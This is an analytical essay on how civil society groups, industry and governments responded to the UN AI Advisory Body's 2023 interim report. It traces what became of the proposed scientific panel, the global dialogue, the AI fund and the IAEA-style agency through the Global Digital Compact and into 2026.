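The interim report has two boxes on the benefits of AI, one about climate change and the other about uses ranging from tutoring apps to fusion research. AlgorithmWatch wrote that the whole section on opportunities "reeks of techno-solutionism", the belief that technology by itself can solve social problems. It argued that talk of AI distracts from the causes of hunger and poverty, such as colonial exploitation, unequal power and war. Derechos Digitales wanted the second box deleted, arguing that anecdotes about good uses encourage the idea that some AI is simply "for good". It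 also warned that the SDGs should not become an excuse for technology that violates human rights, and that spending on AI could take money from more basic welfare programmes.

Bryson would also have deleted the second box, mainly because it was muddled, but called the climate box "superb". AlgorithmWatch criticized the climate box most harshly. It thought that counting better disaster warnings as a contribution to fighting climate change was sarcasm at best and cynicism at worst.

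That criticism singles out the least fitting item in a list that also includes public tracking of companies' emissions and research on carbon removal, which concern the causes of climate change as well as its effects. AlgorithmWatch was right that the report gave no examples to support a sentence about easing poverty and making cities safer. But the box containing that sentence also mentions flood warnings that cover more than 80 countries and protein-prediction tools that over a million researchers use. The Advisory Body also listed techno-solutionism among the risks in its table.

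Nordås made the more convincing version of the objection. AI makes predictions that support decisions, but people still have to make those decisions and argue over who bears the burden. A system that monitors biodiversity does not stop anyone from destroying a habitat. The Advisory Body leaves out this human step when it says that AI "could be a game changer" in the move to a greener future.

Business groups liked the section on benefits much better. The Partnership on AI brings together companies, civil society groups and academics. *PAI’s Response to the UN’s Governing AI for Humanity Interim Report* says that AI already benefits humanity, for instance by helping understaffed hospitals read scans. USCIB, an American business council, stressed AI's potential to reduce economic and social inequalities. CCIA, a trade association, "strongly" agreed with the paragraph on "missed uses", which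 warns against losing the benefits of AI through too much caution, and wanted the Advisory Body to emphasise it. CCIA also wanted the final report to list restrictions on moving data across borders as a risk, so companies can also use the idea of missed uses to argue against regulation.

The Advisory Body gave education as its example of a missed use. Using AI in schools raises concerns about children's privacy and teachers' freedom, but hundreds of millions of students have no good schooling. However, many of the obstacles the Advisory Body had described were matters of infrastructure and cost, and less caution would not bring an AI tutor to a school without power.

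This supports the respondents who put infrastructure first. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence wanted to start with digital public infrastructure (shared digital systems on which public and private services can run), internet connections, and AI skills at every level of education. *Responsible AI Governance* also recommends investment in broadband and electricity. Nordås pointed out that developing countries need these things anyway, so AI is only one more reason to pay for them, although it probably raises the return. The Advisory Body also wanted entrepreneurs in regions that lag behind to be able to build their own AI, and for that they would need data, trained people and computing power as well as broadband.

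AlgorithmWatch and Derechos Digitales had a deeper objection to the language of "trade-offs" in this part of the report. AlgorithmWatch argued that an efficiency gain cannot simply outweigh a violation of human rights, but it later proposed asking whether a system's benefit outweighs its "negative impact to our fundamental rights", which is also a trade-off. Derechos Digitales was more consistent, and wanted governments to apply human rights law's existing tests of whether an interference is lawful, necessary and proportionate, and to ban systems that fail them.

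### Environmental costs

The report raises the environmental impact of AI before the third function, where Kaye wrote that it makes "a late appearance". The box on climate change, near the start, ends with a warning about AI's energy and water consumption. The table of risks includes strain on the environment, climate and natural resources. The Advisory Body also wrote that governance must account for environmental costs throughout the life of hardware and software, and under the first function it proposed standards for measuring environmental impacts.

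Kaye's larger complaint is justified, because none of these passages is longer than a sentence or two. The Advisory Body gave no figures and did not discuss what should happen when AI's growth conflicts with climate targets. It did not mention mining either, although Kaye and AlgorithmWatch both raised rare earth minerals. Derechos Digitales added electronic waste and mines that sometimes use child labour, and observed that some countries bear these burdens while others benefit from the applications. *Responsible AI Governance* also calls for environmental harm to feature prominently in the discussion.

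The interim report's main remedy is to measure energy and water use through global standards and indicators. This would help, since a single country can rarely trace environmental and labour conditions across the whole production chain, and Derechos Digitales wanted the UN to supply such information. But measuring water use does not oblige anyone to reduce it. The Policy Network on Artificial Intelligence suggested considering taxes on consumption with a large environmental impact, which would at least give companies a financial reason to care about the measurements.

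## Should the report have proposed a new agency, and what did governments do with its ideas?

The Advisory Body did not have to propose an agency in December 2023, because its terms of reference required only "a high-level analysis of options" at that stage. The terms also required members to avoid duplicating existing forums and to respect current UN structures, which did little to encourage a bold design.

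However, Guterres had already suggested an agency in the summer of 2023, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), to monitor and verify the peaceful use of AI, according to Lynch (2024) in *Biden administration douses UN's AI governance aspirations*, an article for the development news site Devex. The IAEA is based on a bargain in which states accept safeguards against making weapons and get help with peaceful nuclear technology in return.

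The interim report was also less neutral about institutions than the slogan "form follows function" suggests. Under the fourth principle, the UN AI Advisory Body wrote that using existing institutions was not enough and that new coordinating and supervisory functions "should be entrusted to a new organizational structure". Under the fifth function, it called for a new mechanism to widen access to data, computing power and talent. Governments that disliked new UN bodies therefore had a reason to object, even though the report did not name a specific one.

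A better complaint is that the analysis of options was thin. The Advisory Body covered the lessons from other organisations in one paragraph, with the organisations' names in brackets. Derechos Digitales asked it to set out possible models and justify its comparisons, which ranged from CERN to ICANN, the body that coordinates internet domain names. The request was reasonable because the consultation asked people which structure would work best without giving them detailed alternatives to compare, such as a single agency and a network, with the cost of each.

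### Soft law and hard law

AlgorithmWatch called the seven functions "shockingly under-ambitious". It said that six of them involved only observation, self-regulation and soft law (non-binding guidance), and that the seventh, on compliance, was underdeveloped.

The count is roughly right but incomplete. The sixth function includes rapid response to emergencies, which goes beyond observation. The Advisory Body also wrote that the global framework in the second function might need an international agreement. The count also omits the binding norms in the second guiding principle because they are not part of the functions.

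The report's timetable was ambitious. It allowed 24 to 36 months for negotiating norms, possibly including treaties, and 36 months for setting up enforcement, with liability schemes and a way to settle disputes. If governments had started when the report came out, they would have finished by December 2026. The UN still has no body that enforces rules on AI.

AlgorithmWatch also called the section on compliance "factually flawed". The Advisory Body wrote that a regional AI treaty was "already underway", which AlgorithmWatch considered an understatement because the EU's AI Act and the Council of Europe's convention on AI were both close to agreement. But the Advisory Body's statement was accurate, because the AI Act is a law, not a treaty, and governments were still negotiating the convention.

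AlgorithmWatch's request was milder than its tone. It accepted that a binding global treaty was not feasible while conflicts between countries were increasing. Instead, it wanted the Advisory Body to analyse existing binding laws and write guidelines on how other countries could adopt similar ones. The guidelines would themselves be soft law, but a ministry drafting its first AI bill would probably find them more useful than another set of principles.

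Two industry associations wanted less binding law. CCIA asked the Advisory Body to delete the seventh function, arguing that its duties suit individual governments better and that the UN should avoid "binding enforcement mechanisms". It wanted the UN to build on existing International Organization for Standardization standards, and suggested the Internet Governance Forum as a model for bringing people together. ACT | The App Association (2024), which represents small software companies, thought the UN should provide a forum where countries share good practice. Neither association commented directly on a new agency, but either plan would have left one little to do.

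### An observatory, or better use of what exists

Apollo Research made the most developed proposal for a new body, a UN AI Observatory. The interim report had already mentioned an "observatory function" for research on AI's social effects, and Apollo gave the idea a more technical purpose.

Much of the proposal concerned evaluations, which test what an AI system can do, how likely it is to do it, and whether its behaviour matches what people intend. Governments were starting to base policy on these tests, but Apollo thought the science behind them was still immature. A test may measure a proxy instead of the property that matters, or give results that no one can reliably repeat. A system can also become riskier after release, for instance when someone connects it to the internet, and would then need retesting. The observatory would hold yearly research conferences on such problems and help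 researchers find funding and computing power.

The observatory would also run a protected channel for national AI safety institutes to share findings. Apollo thought it unlikely that every country would have robust testing of its own within five years, so countries without it would gain the most from other countries' findings. The observatory would also keep a database of harms, incidents and near misses, with reports from companies, national databases and, where states agreed, whistleblowers. If a system caused serious harm in one region, governments elsewhere could quickly take it off the market.

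Apollo is an evaluator, so it had a stake in such a body. But the body could start without inspectors or a treaty, which avoids the main difficulty of an IAEA for AI. Its weakness is that it would depend on what companies and governments chose to reveal. A safety institute that found a dangerous capability in a domestic company's model might have commercial or security reasons not to report it.

APC agreed that a UN organ for AI governance was important, but worried about bureaucracy and budgets. It wanted the UN to look first at existing bodies that did related work. It blamed their shortcomings largely on a lack of money and political commitment. A new body would depend on the same member states for both. In 2023, 51 states did not pay their regular UN contributions in full and 140 did not pay on time, according to an Australian statement quoted in Global Policy Forum's *Global Policy UN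 Watch 2024 No.4* (2024). The UN Secretariat responded by restricting hiring and delaying payments.

### The briefing and the American reply

Governments took up the question of new institutions in March 2024. The US had drafted the General Assembly's resolution of 21 March, and more than 120 countries had co-sponsored it. Four days after the vote, the Advisory Body briefed member states on its plans. Lynch, who saw a copy of the presentation, reported that it proposed:

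- a scientific panel that would report every six months
- a high-level contact group that would meet once a year
- a technical forum outside the UN to harmonise standards
- a public-private partnership to build skills and share technology in the developing world
- a small AI office in the UN Secretariat
- a global fund with $10 billion to start with.

The Advisory Body conceded that an agency like the IAEA would be premature for now.

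The US then circulated a paper to other governments. Lynch described it on 25 April as confidential, but the main passages he quoted also appear in the now-public US feedback on the interim report. In that feedback, the US called any proposals for "new processes, panels, funds, partnerships, and/or mechanisms" premature.

The US was responding to the briefing as well as the interim report. The interim report doesn't propose a global fund, and the US wrote that it understood the Advisory Body "may be considering" new UN entities. A reader who compared the US paper only with the interim report might think the US was criticizing proposals that nobody had made.

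Much of the American case was about duplication. Because the risks and benefits of AI depend on how people use it, the US preferred to rely on agencies that already know a particular field. The Food and Agriculture Organization could consider food security, for example, and the World Meteorological Organization weather forecasting. This works for uses of AI within one field, but not for risks from a general-purpose model, such as skill at cyberattacks, which the food agency has no reason to notice.

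The US also wanted the Advisory Body to make clear that its final report was not "a recommendation for action in upcoming UN negotiations". The main upcoming negotiations were on the Global Digital Compact, so this would have separated the report from the talks in which governments were most likely to act on it.

China wanted a larger role for the UN. When the Compact talks opened in early April, a Chinese diplomat said the UN should be "the main channel for AI governance", through a process driven by member states and based on consensus. Such a process would leave less room for companies and civil society, and strict consensus would give every state a veto. Singapore, speaking for small states, welcomed the Compact's first draft and asked for more ambition. Global Policy Forum noted that some Global North states preferred to strengthen existing mechanisms. There appears to be no separate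 published reply to the interim report from the EU, the United Kingdom, India or the G77 group of developing countries, so the written record may make the American objections seem more prominent than they were in the discussions.

Some of the resistance came from within the UN. Diplomats told Lynch about a "turf war" between Gill, the technology envoy, and agencies such as UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which argued that they already did what he was proposing. Gill also led the UN's work on the Compact, and the Advisory Body's secretariat was in the envoy's office, so the agencies had some reason to see the Advisory Body's proposals as his.

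### Does a scientific panel need a consensus first?

The US objected to the scientific panel, arguing that the IPCC succeeded because some evidence and agreement about climate change already existed. AI researchers, by contrast, disagree even about what kind of evidence would support a strong claim about current or future systems. A panel might therefore fail to agree, or present "the particular intuitions of the selected experts" as the view of the whole field.

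The best reply is that such panels exist partly to find out how much experts agree. The IPCC began in 1988, seven years before it concluded that humans had a discernible influence on the climate, so an important part of the consensus formed while it was working. A panel can also report that experts are divided, and a minister is better off knowing this than hearing only from the most confident ones. The UN AI Advisory Body later recommended that the AI panel identify both areas of consensus and areas that need more research.

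Waiting is also risky. The UN's scientific panel warned in its first report, released in July 2026, that by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to act, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

The panel's record so far gives some support to both sides. Its 40 experts first met on 3 March 2026 and published their preliminary report on 1 July, so they agreed on a text within four months, which the US had thought might be very difficult.

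The American worry about how the UN would select the experts has held up better. Salvaggio (2026) objected in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the panel's agreed definition of AI avoids mentioning the people who develop and train it, and thought this attempt at neutrality was itself political. In September, Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic.

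In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for a bloc of 134 developing countries, described a general tension between governments' need for assessments that take political realities into account and scientists' need for freedom from political influence. He said institutions that fail to balance the two lose their authority. Who chooses the experts and who funds their other work matter more when a field has no settled standards of evidence, though these criticisms do not show that the panel was premature.

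### From the April draft to the Global Dialogue

The first draft of the United Nations' *Global Digital Compact* is dated 1 April 2024, a week after the briefing. It took up several of the same ideas, as CADE's *Zero Draft for the Global Digital Compact made available* shows, and repeated the interim report's concern about "missed use". But the fund was now $100 million, a hundredth of the figure in the briefing, and would rely on voluntary contributions. ICT4Peace (2024), a foundation in Geneva, was not convinced by the panel or the fund. It wanted negotiators to explain the reasons for each and to use existing forums.

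| Idea | Briefing, March 2024 | Draft Compact, April 2024 | Final report, September 2024 | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Reports every six months | Included | Reports every year | First report in July 2026 |
| Talks between governments | Yearly contact group | Yearly dialogue | Dialogue twice a year | First Global Dialogue in July 2026 |
| Fund | $10 billion to start | $100 million to start | $350 million to $1 billion a year | Compact asks for financing options |
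| UN office | Small AI office | Office for digital and emerging technology | Small AI office | Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies |
| Agency like the IAEA | Premature | Not reported | Not recommended for now | None |

Governments adopted the Compact on 22 September 2024, only days after the final report came out, so that report can have had little effect on the negotiated text. The interim report and the March briefing had a better chance of influencing it. The Compact provides for the panel and the dialogue. In it, governments also ask the Secretary-General to develop options for voluntary financing that take the Advisory Body's proposed fund into account. This is more cautious than the account in Euronews (2024), which reported that the Compact called on governments and companies to contribute to a global AI fund.

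In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body declined to recommend a new agency "currently". It wrote that nobody had yet made the case for one with powers to monitor, verify and enforce. It also cited member states' lack of appetite for "an expensive new organization", which is a political obstacle rather than evidence about whether AI needs an agency.

The Advisory Body also explained why the IAEA is a poor model. Nuclear weapons require specific materials and are expensive and hard to hide, but none of this is necessarily true of weapons that use AI. This is a strong argument against trying to inspect all AI, but a weaker one against inspecting the largest models, because training them takes enormous data centres that are hard to conceal.

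The Advisory Body named three developments that might justify an agency later: the prospect of uncontrollable AI, systems that no one can trace to a responsible person, company or state, and signs of superintelligence. It then warned that governments that wait for a threat to emerge may respond too late, which is a good reason not to rely on such thresholds. In July 2026, the scientific panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that science could not guarantee that more capable AI would not cause catastrophic harm, even "on its own", according to Xinhua. That sounds close to the first threshold, but the Advisory Body had proposed no way to tell when the world had reached it.

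The arrangements for the panel and the Global Dialogue were modest. CADE's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI and Global Dialogue* describes a 2025 draft under which the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, ITU and UNESCO would support both. Each dialogue would end with a summary by its two co-chairs, which would not commit governments to anything. The General Assembly would review both bodies in the session that opens in September 2027. The US and APC had both wanted the UN to make more use of existing institutions, and these arrangements largely did so, although the US had opposed creating a panel at all.

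The 2024 paper gave the Biden administration's position. The Trump administration has been more hostile. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the Security Council that the US rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI.

### What the responses changed

The consultation's clearest effect was on data. In its final report, the UN AI Advisory Body acknowledged feedback that it had said too little about how the sourcing, use and non-disclosure of AI training data threaten rights and concentrate economic power. It also recommended a global framework for AI training data, a proposal that Lynch's account of the March briefing does not mention.

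Submissions that arrived after 25 March cannot have caused the Advisory Body's decision against an agency, because it told member states at a briefing that day that the IAEA idea was premature. The briefing took place six days before the original deadline for comments and a month before Lynch reported on the US paper. The Advisory Body attributed its decision to the consultations, and governments may have made the same point in earlier meetings.

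The Advisory Body seems to have taken some wording from Apollo Research. It wrote that the UN could offer researchers a "safe harbour" to exchange ideas on the "state of the art". Apollo had used both expressions in the same way, so a coincidence is unlikely, although the Advisory Body didn't credit it. The panel was not Apollo's idea, since it goes back to the interim report's first function and was in the briefing five days before the date on Apollo's submission.

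After Kaye and Derechos Digitales complained about gaps on OHCHR and competition law, the final report also suggested that OHCHR could lend staff to the AI office and that policy workshops could discuss using antitrust law against concentrated power. The Advisory Body did not link either addition to the feedback, and the final report was much longer, so it might well have mentioned both anyway.

The changes that suited the US are harder to explain. The final report limits the UN's role in standards to providing a forum, and the proposed fund is far smaller than the one in the briefing. But the briefing had already placed the standards forum outside the UN, and the draft Compact had cut the fund more than three weeks before Lynch's article. The US may have lobbied privately for both changes, but the dates alone cannot show that it did.
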